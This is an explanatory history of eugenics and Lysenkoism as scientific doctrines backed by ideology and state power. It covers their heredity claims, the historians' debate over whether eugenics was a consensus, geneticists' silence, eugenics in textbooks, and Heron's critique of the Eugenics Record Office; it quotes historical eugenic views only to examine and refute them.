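# Eugenics and Lysenkoism as Scientific Consensus Shaped by Ideology and State Power

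## What did eugenicists and Lysenkoists claim about heredity?

Eugenics was a programme for improving human populations by controlling who has children, and the theories of heredity its supporters used to justify it. It began in Britain in the 1880s, and by the end of the First World War it had organised followings in much of Europe and the Americas. Lysenkoism was a Soviet doctrine from the 1930s to the 1960s, named after the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who held that the heredity of plants and animals changes with the conditions they live in. The Soviet government made it official in August 1948 and shut down research in genetics. Many qualified biologists publicly endorsed one theory or the other. Both were badly wrong, though each contained some truth.

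The English scientist Francis Galton (1822–1911), a cousin of Charles Darwin, founded eugenics and, in 1883, coined its name from the Greek for "good in stock". *Life of Francis Galton*, by the statistician Karl Pearson (1857–1936), reprints the footnote in which Galton offered the word as a neater term than "viriculture", his earlier attempt. Pearson led eugenic research in London after Galton. In the United States, the biologist Charles Davenport (1866–1944) directed the Eugenics Record Office (ERO) at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which collected family histories from 1910. Harry Laughlin (1880–1943) ran the office for him and drafted a model sterilization law.

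The two main Soviet figures, Nikolai Vavilov and Lysenko, were rivals. Vavilov, a plant geneticist, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for breeding, and in 1929 he became president of VASKhNIL, the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences. Lysenko, the son of a Ukrainian peasant, took over that post in 1938. Vavilov died in prison in 1943 (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*).

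### Genes, carriers and acquired traits

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops and functions. People have two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two, at random, to each child. Genes come in different variants. A dominant variant shows its effect even in a single copy, while a recessive variant shows its effect only in someone who inherits it from both parents. Someone with one copy of the variant for a recessive condition is a carrier, who does not show the condition but can pass the variant on.

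Phenylketonuria is a real example. People with this recessive condition cannot break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, and without treatment it builds up and damages the brain. Write A for the ordinary variant and a for the recessive one. If both parents are carriers (Aa), four combinations are equally likely:

| | A from the father | a from the father |
|---|---|---|
| **A from the mother** | AA: unaffected | Aa: carrier |
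| **a from the mother** | Aa: carrier | aa: affected |

On average, one in four children of a carrier couple has the condition and two in four are carriers. A carrier couple with four children has about a 32% chance (three-quarters to the fourth power) of having no affected child, which is one reason recessive conditions can appear unexpectedly. Two affected parents (aa and aa) have no A to pass on, so all their children are affected, and checking for this pattern is a sharp test of whether a trait is a simple recessive.

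The monk Gregor Mendel worked out the ratios in which traits appear in the offspring of crossed pea plants and published them in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900. Mendel had chosen traits that each depend on a single gene. Most traits, such as height, depend on many genes of small effect and on the environment, but some of Mendel's early followers treated each visible trait as a "unit character" with its own gene.

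An acquired trait is one that an organism develops during its life, such as a blacksmith's muscles or a plant's stunted growth in poor soil. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that offspring could inherit such traits, and Darwin thought this possible too. The German biologist August Weismann disagreed, arguing that changes to the rest of the body do not affect the cells that produce eggs and sperm. By the 1920s most geneticists sided with Weismann, although Lamarck's view kept some respectable defenders, especially in France and Germany.

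### The eugenic theory

Eugenicists usually presented their case as a single chain of reasoning, but its links are separate claims, and one can fail while another holds.

According to Allen (2011), in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, most eugenicists believed that heredity largely or wholly determined intelligence, criminality, alcoholism, pauperism and insanity. Their favourite example was "feeblemindedness", a loose label for low intelligence or social failure, which they treated as one inherited condition. Davenport (1911), in *Heredity in Relation to Eugenics*, put this belief in exact Mendelian terms. He wrote that low mentality comes from the absence of some factor, so that two "mentally defective" parents have only defective children, and two carriers should expect one defective child in four.

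These are the two crosses described above, applied to people whom fieldworkers and institutions had labelled feebleminded. Davenport's evidence was a set of family trees that the psychologist Henry Goddard had compiled at a training school in Vineland, New Jersey. Davenport stated his laws even though he admitted on the same pages that mental ability runs through every grade from idiocy to brilliance, which makes a unit character hard to recognise. He explained talent similarly, and thought musical gifts came from the loss of something that holds other people back. This meant that genius and feeblemindedness were inherited in the same way, which he noticed was odd but accepted. As late as 1919, he attributed love of the sea in naval officers' families to a single recessive gene.

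Davenport was not alone among geneticists in this. Reginald Punnett of Cambridge, for whom the grid above is named, told the First International Eugenics Congress in 1912 that feeblemindedness seemed to be "a case of simple Mendelian inheritance", according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Eugenics* timeline. Pearson's school distrusted Mendelian genetics and instead measured how closely relatives resemble one another, without assuming a gene for each trait. Refuting the single-gene account therefore did not refute the broader belief that social failure is mostly hereditary.

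That broader belief often came with a low opinion of social reform. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) quotes Punnett's 1905 textbook: "Education is to man what manure is to the pea." Punnett argued that schooling benefits the person who receives it but does not change the inborn nature of that person's children. He was right about the biology, but his conclusion that lasting progress is a matter of breeding does not follow, because a society can teach each new generation.

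Eugenicists also believed that the "unfit" were having more children than the "fit", so that good inborn qualities would dwindle. Galton (1904), in *Eugenics*, thought that advanced civilisation tends to lower fertility in the upper classes. Davenport put the cost of the "unfit" to the United States at over 100 million dollars a year. He counted half a million insane, feebleminded, epileptic, blind and deaf people, 80,000 prisoners and 100,000 paupers, and thought it probable that the ineffective share of the population was slowly rising. A census can establish a gap in birth rates between rich and poor, but that gap threatens a population's inborn quality only if the difference between rich and poor is itself inborn, which eugenicists needed to prove.

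Finally, eugenicists claimed that controlling reproduction would reverse the decline. Galton emphasized encouraging the "useful classes" to contribute more than their share to the next generation. Davenport hoped that young people would learn to "fall in love intelligently", but he also wanted the state to stop some people from having children. In another text, *Eugenics*, he called for confining every "imbecile" of reproductive age, or sterilizing them if confinement proved impracticable. Carriers, who cannot be identified by their appearance or behaviour, complicate the calculation of whether such measures could work and how quickly.

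### Who counts as unfit

Even if all these claims had been correct, they would not have settled who is fit or unfit, which is a value judgement. Galton partly recognised this. He conceded that the goodness of a character depends on the civilisation around it, and he proposed to leave morals out as far as possible. He then relied on a list of qualities that he thought nearly everyone except "cranks" would accept, including health, energy, ability and "manliness". Yet in the same lecture he ranked social classes by their "civic usefulness", which reintroduced moral judgement.

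Laughlin's model sterilization law of 1922, reproduced in Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, names ten "socially inadequate" classes. They include the blind, the deaf, people with tuberculosis, orphans, the homeless and paupers, whatever the cause of their condition. No experiment on heredity could show that orphans belong on this list. The law's genetic test comes after the list. It covers anyone who would probably have inadequate offspring in at least one case in four, and anyone at least half of whose offspring would receive the genes without necessarily showing their effect. Because a carrier passes a recessive variant to half of his or her children on average, the test includes people who have no visible condition themselves.

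### Lysenko's theory

Eugenicists thought circumstances could hardly change heredity, while Lysenko thought circumstances produced it. He also used eugenics to attack geneticists, writing to Stalin in October 1947 that Mendelian genetics served the purposes of eugenics and racism in the West. He called his own doctrine Michurinist biology, after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, who had died in 1935. Borinskaya and colleagues write that Michurin's main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's doctrine.

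Lysenko gave his fullest statement on heredity in his address to the VASKhNIL session of August 1948, *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko, 1950). He denied that organisms contain any separate hereditary substance, and so denied genes as geneticists understood them. He said that every particle of a living body has heredity, which he defined as the body's property of needing certain conditions and responding to them in a certain way. He accepted that chromosomes, the threads in the cell nucleus on which geneticists had located the genes, exist and play a part in sexual reproduction, but he rejected "the chromosome theory of heredity".

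Lysenko therefore thought that a breeder could "educate" plants. In his account, a plant in unfamiliar conditions changes its metabolism, its changed body produces changed seed, and the offspring come to need the new conditions. His main example was cereals. Winter wheat, sown in autumn, needs a spell of cold before it will flower, while spring wheat does not. Lysenko said that growing spring wheat in the cold turned it into winter wheat within two or three generations. He also reported that hard wheat, with 28 chromosomes, had become soft wheat, with 42, after two to four autumn sowings. He said this change happened without intermediate forms.

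Lysenko's main exhibit at the session was a tomato graft. He had grafted a shoot from a strain with divided leaves and yellowish fruit onto rootstock from a strain with potato-like leaves and red fruit. Most seedlings from the rootstock's own fruit resembled the rootstock strain, but six had divided leaves, and some of those six bore yellow fruit. Lysenko took this as proof that hereditary traits had passed through the graft without any exchange of chromosomes. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii suspected accidental cross-pollination. Lysenko answered that crosses between these strains always have divided leaves and red fruit, so the yellow-fruited plants could not be crosses.

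Lysenko's reply was clever and depended on Mendel's rule of dominance, but it explained less than he supposed. Any of the six that bore red fruit would have looked just like accidental crosses, and a few stray seeds from the other strain would account for the yellow ones. Lysenko gave no total for the crop, and he dismissed statistics in general.

Lysenko also held that members of the same species help one another rather than compete, and that real struggle takes place only between species. He regarded the contrary view as a reactionary mistake that Darwin had taken from the economist Thomas Malthus. Natural selection works largely through differences in survival and reproduction among members of one species. Lysenko replaced it with direct adaptation to the environment but still called himself a Darwinist.

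### What has stood up

The single-gene account of social traits failed early. In 1924 Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, declared the unit-character doctrine dead. According to Allen, Jennings thought well-informed geneticists had given it up ten to fifteen years before. "Feeblemindedness" turned out not to be a single condition, and no gene for pauperism or criminality exists. In 1913 the statistician David Heron pointed out that even the ERO's own records contained couples who were both "defective" but had normal children (Cain summarises his paper in *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*).

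Eugenicists were partly right that mental traits run in families for biological reasons. Many traits, including performance on intelligence tests, are partly heritable, which means that some of the variation among people in a given population comes from genetic differences. But heritability does not measure how much a change in circumstances could alter a trait. Phenylketonuria, for example, fits Davenport's scheme because it is a recessive condition that causes severe intellectual disability, yet a special diet from the first weeks of life prevents most of the damage.

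Less of Lysenko's theory survives. DNA in the chromosomes carries nearly all of an organism's heredity, and living conditions do not rewrite it to suit the organism's needs. X-rays and some chemicals alter genes, as Lysenko granted, but haphazardly. Spring and winter wheat have different variants of a few genes. Soft wheat has 14 more chromosomes than hard wheat, which came from a wild grass that crossed with an ancestral wheat thousands of years ago, and cold cannot produce them. Lysenko's "converted" fields probably contained stray soft-wheat seed, which grew into plants that survived winters that killed the hard wheat.

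Vernalization, the technique that made Lysenko famous, rests on a real effect. If farmers chill the moistened seed of winter cereals, they can sow it in spring and the plants will still flower that year. Borinskaya and colleagues trace earlier studies of this effect to John Klippart in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia in the nineteenth century, and to Gustav Gassner in Germany in the early twentieth. None of them found that it increased yields. Lysenko wrongly claimed that it did, and that the plants passed the effect on to their offspring. In fact, each new generation of seed has to be chilled again, and vernalization failed on Soviet farms.

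Some Russian writers now present Lysenko as a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that do not alter the DNA sequence. A few such changes pass from parent to offspring, particularly in plants. But they act on genes, whose existence Lysenko denied, and they do not turn one species of wheat into another.

### Timeline, 1883–1965

| Year | Eugenics | Soviet genetics and Lysenkoism |
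|---|---|---|
| 1883 | Galton coins the word "eugenics" | |
| 1900 | Botanists rediscover Mendel's work | |
| 1907 | Indiana passes the first US sterilization law; the Eugenics Education Society opens in London | |
| 1910 | The ERO opens | |
| 1912 | London hosts the First International Eugenics Congress | |
| 1927 | The US Supreme Court upholds Virginia's sterilization law | |
| 1929 | | Vavilov becomes president of VASKhNIL; Lysenko promotes vernalization |
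| 1931 | | The government orders farms to adopt vernalization |
| 1935 | | Vavilov loses the presidency; Lysenko adopts Michurin's name for his ideas |
| 1938 | | Lysenko becomes president of VASKhNIL |
| 1939 | The ERO closes | |
| 1940 | | Police arrest Vavilov, who dies in prison in 1943 |
| 1948 | | The August session of VASKhNIL ends open genetics |
| 1953 | | Stalin dies; Khrushchev later backs Lysenko |
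| 1955 | | More than 300 scientists sign a letter against Lysenko's dominance |
| 1964 | | Khrushchev falls, and Lysenko loses government support |
| 1965 | | Lysenko loses the directorship of the Institute of Genetics |

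## How widely did scientists accept eugenics?

Historians still disagree about whether eugenics was ever a scientific consensus. The word covered a belief about heredity, a political aim and a set of laws. Most geneticists held some version of the belief in the first quarter of the twentieth century. Many continued to support the aim for decades afterward, but they never agreed on the laws.

### The dispute over a consensus

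The novelist Michael Crichton used eugenics as a warning against trusting scientific agreement on climate change. In a passage reprinted in *The Bandwagon of Perdition* (2021), from the conservative American website PJ Media, he described a theory of impending crisis that "quickly draws support from leading scientists, politicians and celebrities around the world". PJ Media adds that experts accepted both eugenics and Lysenkoism because the theories had gained too much political prestige to dispute.

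Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, answers Crichton in her book *Why Trust Science?* (2019), where eugenics is one of five cases in which science supposedly went wrong. In an interview also titled *Why Trust Science?*, she gave the journalist Paul Rosenberg her conclusion: "there was no consensus on eugenics". She argues that Crichton's inference would fail even if his history were right, because a mistake by one group of scientists a century ago does not prove that a different group is wrong about something else today. That is true, but we can still learn from an old mistake how experts come to agree on an error.

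Oreskes also thinks Crichton has the history wrong. She says that scientists argued about eugenics at length in the 1920s, in leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, and that many of the objectors were scientists themselves. She singles out British socialists, including the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal, who pointed out the class bias in many eugenic programmes. Oreskes thinks political values helped science here, because people with different politics noticed an assumption that others had missed.

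Allen agrees that scientists openly criticised eugenics and traces the criticism back to 1913. But he finds that little of it reached print before 1925, and that most of what did stayed in academic journals. The argument Oreskes describes therefore came more than a decade after the first American sterilization law.

Aylward and colleagues give the strongest evidence on the other side, the career of R. A. Fisher (1890–1962). Fisher laid much of the groundwork of modern statistics and of population genetics, the study of how gene variants spread. He was also a eugenicist from his student days until his death. During the First World War the Eugenics Education Society, Britain's main eugenic campaign group, began paying him £100 a year plus his weekly train fare for about a quarter of his working time. He wrote his famous 1918 paper, which reconciled Mendel's genetics with the statistical study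 of relatives, in the society's offices. His book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), a founding text of modern evolutionary theory, ends with a eugenic account of why civilisations decline. Aylward and colleagues conclude that eugenics was not a fringe doctrine.

The early leadership of the Genetical Society, the professional body British geneticists founded in 1919, suggests that eugenics had support among established scientists. Its first six presidents, who served until 1943, all had some tie to eugenics. The former prime minister Arthur Balfour was an honorary member of the Eugenics Education Society, Punnett and Edith Rebecca Saunders were ordinary members, and Fisher sat on its council. Haldane had helped to run Oxford University's eugenics society as a student, and the animal geneticist Francis Crew signed a eugenic manifesto in 1939. Some of these ties were weak,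 and presidents are not a random sample of geneticists.

The physician and historian Thomas Matthew Morgan offers a third view in *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (2024). He argues that many scientists who backed eugenic policies knew the evidence was shaky and expected the policies to supply data, while advocates used their standing as experts to dismiss critics. He therefore rejects the explanations that eugenics rested on pseudoscience or on a faulty consensus. His main subject is Davenport, and the description fits Davenport better than Fisher, who defended eugenics in technical papers for decades and by all appearances believed in it.

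### Heredity, action and law

Separating three questions resolves much of this dispute: whether heredity largely determines mental and social traits, whether society should try to influence who has children, and whether the measures eugenicists proposed were justified. A scientist could answer yes to one and no to another. Haldane drew a similar line in the preface to *Heredity and Politics* (1938). He doubted that many biologists would dispute the book's basic biology, but he expected many people to reject his conclusions on more controversial topics.

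| Scientist | Does heredity largely determine mental and social traits? | Should society influence who has children? | View of eugenic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Bateson | Yes (1909) | Expected societies to do so (1909) | Stayed out of the campaigns (1921) |
| Reginald Punnett | Yes (1905) | Yes (1912) | For confining the "feebleminded" (1912), but thought it far too slow by 1917 |
| R. A. Fisher | Yes (1918) | Yes (from 1911) | For voluntary sterilization (1924–1931) |
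| J. B. S. Haldane | An open question (1924) | Yes, but without protecting class privilege (1924) | Against American practice (1927) |
| Lionel Penrose | Only in part (1938) | No (1934) | Against sterilization (1934) |
| Thomas Hunt Morgan | Unproven (1925) | Social reform looked quicker (1925) | Against more "elimination" while the causes were unknown (1925) |
| Herbert Jennings | Not apart from environment (1924) | Yes, for serious hereditary defects (1930) | Against Laughlin's case for limiting immigration (1924) |
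| Franz Boas | Unproven (1916) | Not before eugenicists had shown which traits are hereditary (1916) | Opposed eugenics throughout |

Bateson gave genetics its name and led the Mendelian school in Britain. Penrose, a doctor who studied the causes of intellectual disability, took over Fisher's chair of eugenics in London in 1945. Morgan ran the American laboratory that showed chromosomes carry genes, and Boas was an anthropologist at Columbia University.

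In the heredity column, the three clear yeses date from 1918 or earlier, and the doubts begin in 1916. Some of the change came from new results in genetics, but where people had trained also mattered. Fisher learned his genetics in Cambridge from the books of Bateson and Punnett, who treated genes as close to destiny. Haldane had attended biology lectures in Oxford, where he was taught that every visible character depends on both heredity and environment. Aylward and colleagues think this stayed with him. If so, his teachers as well as his socialism influenced his objections to class-biased eugenics, which weakens Oreskes's example a little.

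Doubts about the inheritance of "feeblemindedness" did not always extend to claims about race. The historian William Provine (1986) found that the dominant belief among geneticists between 1900 and 1924 was that human races differ by heredity in important mental traits. He saw no change in their attitudes to race differences between 1925 and 1939, when criticism of eugenics was becoming common.

The middle column contains the fewest outright rejections of eugenics. Jennings attacked the eugenicists' biology in 1924, but in 1930 he wrote that society must stop a defective gene wherever it can recognise one. Penrose was unusual in rejecting eugenics entirely. He liked to invert eugenic ideas, and in 1949 he told the Eugenics Society that if fitness means surviving and reproducing, the large families it worried about were fitter than the "infertile intellectuals".

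Scientists disagreed most about eugenic measures. Haldane wrote in 1927 that many of the things done in America in the name of eugenics were justified by science about as much as the Inquisition was by the gospels. Fisher was campaigning for a British sterilization bill at the time, but he left the Eugenics Society's council in 1941 because he thought it had stopped listening to geneticists.

### Left-wing eugenics

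Most of the socialist critics whom Oreskes praises did not reject eugenics. In a 1924 essay, Haldane credited the Eugenics Education Society with persuading some intelligent people to have more children, but complained that many of its members opposed measures to help the children of the poor. He called this "a curious policy to combat evils due to economic inequality by perpetuating that inequality". The zoologist Julian Huxley, another reformer, campaigned from inside the society. The biologist Lancelot Hogben was much ruder about it, listing anti-Semitism, colour prejudice and snobbery among its attractions.

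The American geneticist Hermann Muller had the most ambitious version of eugenics. In *Out of the night*, Muller (1936) warned that civilised life had suspended natural selection, so harmful mutations would build up unless people managed their own heredity. But he thought a cooperative society had to come before any genetic programme. He was working in Vavilov's institute in Moscow when he published the book, and he hoped the Soviet Union would be that society.

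In 1939 Muller drafted a joint statement, which survives among his papers as *Muller's Geneticists Manifesto with note and signatories*. *Nature* printed it as "Social Biology and Population Improvement", and 23 scientists signed it, including Haldane, Crew and even Hogben. The signatories wanted parents, once society was fairer, to choose deliberately for health, intelligence and fellow feeling in the next generation. The manifesto also denied that good or bad genes belong to particular peoples, and held that nobody can compare the inborn worth of individuals while they grow up in such unequal conditions. Some later writers describe it as a rejection of eugenics because of these passages, but the Science News headline *Plan for Improving Population Drawn by Famed Geneticists* (1939) was more accurate.

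In *The Bare Replacement*, Donohue found archival evidence that the prominent geneticists Curt Stern and Theodosius Dobzhansky continued to defend eugenics after 1945. Donohue argues that advances in genetics encouraged such supporters, who thought eugenics finally had a scientific basis. Among the dissenters, the geneticist Michael Lerner pointed out in 1968 that everyone carries several harmful variants on average, so a thorough programme against carriers would end the human race.

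### How silence passed for agreement

Some of the best-qualified critics kept their opinions private. In January 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan wrote to Davenport complaining about "reckless statements" in the *Journal of Heredity*, the magazine of the American Breeders' Association. That year he resigned from one of the association's committees because it was claiming more than it could justify, but he gave his reasons only in a letter to Davenport. He told Bateson that he did not want people to see the geneticist as "the tail to the eugenic kite".

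Thomas Matthew Morgan warns historians against treating such silence as complicity. Geneticists may have expected more from private persuasion than from a public fight, or they may have been unwilling to spend the time or afraid of offending their funders. These are reasonable guesses, but the public did not see geneticists' private letters, and Davenport, a well-known geneticist, constantly spoke in favor of eugenics. Allen concludes that people outside the field got the clear impression that geneticists approved.

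In Britain the silence was more deliberate. Bateson sympathised with the aims of eugenics but wanted to keep the young science of genetics independent. When he gave the Eugenics Education Society's annual lecture in 1921, he said that he had never joined the society and that alliances between pure and applied science were "as dangerous as those of spiders", in which one partner tends to eat the other.

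After Bateson died in February 1926, the renamed Eugenics Society tried again. Its president, Charles Darwin's son Leonard, was drafting a sterilization bill and wanted geneticists to vouch for the science. In February 1927 the society sent members of the Genetical Society a letter asking for their support. Fisher and Huxley signed it with three others who belonged to both societies: the embryologist Ernest MacBride, the physician C. J. Bond and the biologist Alexander Carr-Saunders.

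The five disagreed about heredity. MacBride believed that offspring inherit acquired traits, which Fisher thought was wrong, and in 1914 Carr-Saunders had published a long criticism of eugenic research for neglecting the environment. But they shared the aim, and the letter presented it as the judgement of biologists with special knowledge of heredity. According to Aylward and colleagues, the letter brought in only four recruits within about a month, but one of them was Saunders, who had founded the Genetical Society with Bateson.

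In September 1930 the potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman wrote to *The Times* about the Eugenics Society's latest sterilization proposals. He said that British geneticists had been unwise to hold themselves "rather sternly aloof" from such bodies, and that "retribution has overtaken us". He feared that eugenicists could now speak as if the whole profession supported them.

Four years later the Genetical Society had a chance to change course. A member named E. C. Richardson, who bred rabbits, had suggested in the autumn of 1933 that the society answer the Nazis' unscientific claims about Jews. The committee preferred to wait until the Nazis had committed themselves further. In May 1934 *The Times* quoted a Nazi official, Wilhelm Kube, who defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10 per cent of "Jewish blood". Geneticists knew this was nonsense, since heredity does not work in percentages of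 blood. Richardson wrote to Haldane, then the society's president, and proposed a letter to the newspaper.

Haldane despised Nazi race theory and had spoken against it in public. But he replied that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting", and advised Richardson to propose a motion. On 30 June 1934, at the society's annual meeting in Charles Darwin's old house, Richardson proposed that the committee be allowed to state the society's views in the press on scientific questions about heredity. Salaman, who was Jewish, seconded him. The motion lost by ten votes to five.

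The vote did not endorse the Nazis or eugenics. The motion never mentioned Germany, and members could oppose it simply because they did not want a committee speaking for them all. Haldane continued to address the public as an individual, for example in a lecture that November, *Human Biology and Politics* (1934). But a professional body has an authority that its members lack on their own, and British geneticists as a group gave the public no view on "blood percentages". The Royal Anthropological Institute had already used its authority that spring, when the anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith wrote to *The Times* on its behalf.

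### Eugenics in schools and colleges

Students were even less likely to hear about the disagreement. Selden, in *Eugenics Popularization*, reports that by 1928 eugenics was a topic in 376 American college courses with about 20,000 students. Harvard, Columbia, Cornell and Brown offered such courses. Those 20,000 were only around 2% of American college students, and a course that covered eugenics did not necessarily recommend it.

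School textbooks are better evidence because they reached far more people and took a position on eugenics. Selden found that most of the high school science texts published between 1914 and 1948 presented it as legitimate science. These texts taught that the "unfit" were having too many children, and that immigration limits, segregation and sterilization were worthwhile policies.

The website Textbook History has examined 83 American high school biology textbooks and 43 college ones from 1904 to 1973. Its ratings show that what students learned about eugenics depended heavily on which textbook their school bought. George Hunter's *A Civic Biology* (1914), which became famous when Tennessee prosecuted John Scopes for teaching evolution from it, scores 4, for "strongly eugenic". Hunter called the "feeble-minded" parasites and wrote that we would kill such families off to stop them from spreading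 if our humanity allowed it. Two rival textbooks, from 1912 and 1916, score zero.

Textbook History dates the end of eugenics as credible American science to about 1915, when Morgan's laboratory began publishing its work on fruit flies, or to the later 1930s at the latest. The earlier date is hard to defend because many geneticists still supported eugenic aims in the 1920s. Whichever date is used, schools kept teaching eugenics long after it had lost its scientific standing. Allen notes that it was still in high school biology textbooks well into the 1950s.

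## Why did published criticism fail to stop eugenic research?

In 1913, three years after the ERO opened, David Heron published a detailed and largely correct attack on its research. The ERO went on collecting family histories for another 26 years. Geneticists found Heron easy to ignore because he came from a rival school, and the critics they trusted said little in public before the mid-1920s. The office also depended mainly on a single funder, which was slow to act on the criticism it heard.

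### From gossip to genes

The ERO trained 258 field workers between 1910 and 1924, according to Arizona State University's *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)*. Most had degrees in biology. Davenport sent many of them to asylums, orphanages and other institutions to record the traits of residents and their relatives. He had listed the traits in a *Trait Book*, with help from the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Yerkes.

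One field worker, Anna Wendt Finlayson, traced the relatives of patients at a Pennsylvania hospital for the insane. Her study, *The Dack Family* (Finlayson, 1916), covers the descendants of Irish immigrants who had reached the state's coal-mining region about a century earlier. Allen reprints some of its opening descriptions. William Dack had died almost fifty years before, so Finlayson relied on old settlers, who remembered "a peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep. Her evidence that William and his second wife were first cousins came from a woman she interviewed, who had heard it from a resident who had since died. Finlayson did meet James Dack, whom the neighbours called "Rotten Jimmy" because of the ulcers on his legs, and she judged from his conversation that he had a "child-like mind".

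Finlayson then turned the descriptions into labels. Her main label for the Dacks was lack of emotional control, rather than "feeblemindedness", and she gave it to 20 men and 45 women, according to NCJRS (1988), an American criminal justice library. She also tended to hold the Dack women responsible when their husbands abused them, so the label partly reflected her views on how wives should behave. A pedigree chart reduced each relative to a symbol, so anyone who looked only at the chart could not tell the people she had interviewed from those she knew through villagers' memories.

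Finally, Finlayson concluded that a quick temper is a Mendelian dominant trait because it had not skipped a generation. Dominant traits don't skip generations, but neither does any common trait, and most large families have somebody quick-tempered in every generation.

Davenport's theory that "feeblemindedness" is recessive was even harder to contradict, because a recessive trait may skip generations. A field worker could explain almost any child by deciding that a normal parent was a carrier:

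| Labels of the parents | Label of the child | Explanation under the recessive theory |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Normal | No difficulty |
| Both normal | Feebleminded | Both parents are carriers |
| One normal, one feebleminded | Normal | The child is a carrier |
| One normal, one feebleminded | Feebleminded | The normal parent is a carrier |
| Both feebleminded | Feebleminded | The theory predicts this |
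| Both feebleminded | Normal | None, unless a label is wrong or the father is another man |

Ratios across many families offer a further test, but the ERO's way of finding families distorted those ratios. Its workers started from patients, so they missed carrier couples whose children were all unaffected. They would miss about 32% of carrier couples with four children this way. In the remaining four-child families, a true recessive would affect at least about 37% of the children, not 25%. A ratio of one in four in such records would therefore have counted against Davenport's theory.

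### Heron's critique

Heron worked under Pearson at the Galton Laboratory in London. He went through the ERO's published tables and, as Allen quotes him, found data presented with "extraordinary carelessness" and collected with a bias towards Mendelism.

The bias began with the ERO's instructions, which Cain reports told field workers to "make a special search" for the relatives whom a Mendelian pattern required. In *The Study of Human Heredity*, an ERO bulletin, Davenport, Laughlin and colleagues discussed a "feeble-minded" father about whose parents little was known. They advised that if the parents turned out to be normal, it would be worth searching the ancestry of each for affected individuals. Doctors who study family diseases also look for affected relatives, but the search misleads if workers look hardest where the theory requires one, because gossip about a big enough family will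 nearly always supply a candidate.

Heron also found that the tables contradicted one another. People who "died early" in one entry married and had 12 children in another. Davenport treated carriers as normal in some cases and as halfway to feebleminded in others. He classed alcoholism as normal, as a hidden defect or as an open one, whichever fit the pattern.

Heron's most damaging evidence concerned couples in which both partners were "defective". Under the theory he was criticizing, all their children should have been defective too, but he counted 10 exceptions in 112 cases in one set of data and 15 in 22 in another. Mistaken labels or unknown fathers might explain the 10 exceptions, but they could hardly explain the 15 unless the labels were too unreliable for the data to support any theory.

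Pearson and Gustav Jaederholm then analysed intelligence tests of 301 children from special classes in Stockholm and 261 normal children. Over 60% of the "defective" children had scores that also occurred among the normal ones, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson and Jaederhølm (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. If one gene divided the two groups, the scores should have shown some break. Pearson estimated in a further pamphlet that intelligence tests alone could safely pick out only the lowest 10% to 20% of the special-class children, according to the same project's *Pearson (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*.

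Heron and Pearson criticized the ERO's work but not eugenics itself. Heron wrote that he had "the highest hopes for the new science" and feared that work like Davenport's would discredit it. In one respect he was stricter than Davenport, who advised that "weakness should marry strength". Heron thought this rule dangerous because, on Davenport's own theory, it would produce normal-looking carriers and hide the defect for generations. Pearson wanted better standards for deciding whom to segregate. A reader could therefore accept all their criticism of the ERO and still support locking people up.

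Davenport quickly answered with *A reply to Dr. Heron's strictures* (Davenport, 1913), published in *Science* that November. The following year the ERO published a 43-page rebuttal, Davenport and Rosanoff's *Reply to the criticism of recent American work by Dr. Heron* (1914). It combines Davenport's answer to Heron with an essay by the psychiatrist Aaron Rosanoff on Mendelism and nervous disease.

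Heron got a fair hearing, at least in Britain. *A Criticism of the New Nomenclature* (1914), a notice in the British medical journal *The Hospital*, recommended his pamphlet to everyone interested in the subject and remarked on how easily workers obsessed by one theory make facts fit it. But the reviewer thought Pearson's definition of mental deficiency, a low score on an intelligence test, was too narrow. Experts still disagreed about what mental deficiency was when the notice appeared, three days after Britain's Mental Deficiency Act came into force.

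### What the geneticists added

In 1925 Morgan, the fruit fly geneticist, wrote that it was "extravagant" to claim a single Mendelian factor for feeblemindedness until somebody had defined where the condition begins and ends, and had found out how many different physical defects could produce it. He was right to put definition first, because field workers' ratios mean nothing if they would label different people feebleminded, and a single ratio for a group with several conditions describes none of them. Doctors now know that the label covered many conditions, some of them genetic and others due to infection, injury or a lack of iodine.

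Morgan also pointed out that families pass on habits and living conditions as well as genes, so pedigrees mix two kinds of inheritance. Crime and drunkenness in a poor family might be "communicated rather than inherited". Davenport's 1916 pedigrees showing the "inheritance" of pellagra are an example of this confusion. Pellagra comes from a lack of the vitamin niacin, and relatives who eat the same poor diet tend to get it together.

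Jennings, who had rejected the idea of unit characters, explained that even a correct pedigree would not predict how a person would turn out, because the same genes can produce very different results under different conditions. He compared an adult's characteristics to an automobile, which does not yet exist in the metal ore. The evidence that conditions matter came from ordinary laboratory work. Allen's *Flaws in Eugenics Research* gives the example of fruit flies with the same genes that looked different when they grew up at slightly different temperatures.

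Boas had raised a more basic objection in 1916. He wrote that eugenicists ought to begin by finding out which traits are hereditary, but that they had turned "Nature not nurture" into a dogma. Davenport's 1928 article on crime supports this criticism. Davenport granted that bigamy is a crime in one country and normal in another, and that heredity and environment probably both play some part in every case, but he devoted the rest of the article to hereditary criminals.

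### Laughlin's prison survey

Boas's objection applies equally to the ERO's statistics. In 1921 Laughlin asked the heads of American prisons to list their inmates by nationality. He divided each nationality's share of the prisoners by its share of the general population, so a result of 1.0 meant the group had as many prisoners as expected for its size. The results were at or below 1.0 for northern Europeans and well above it for southern and eastern Europeans. Laughlin presented the figures to the congressional committee on immigration as evidence of inherited criminal tendencies.

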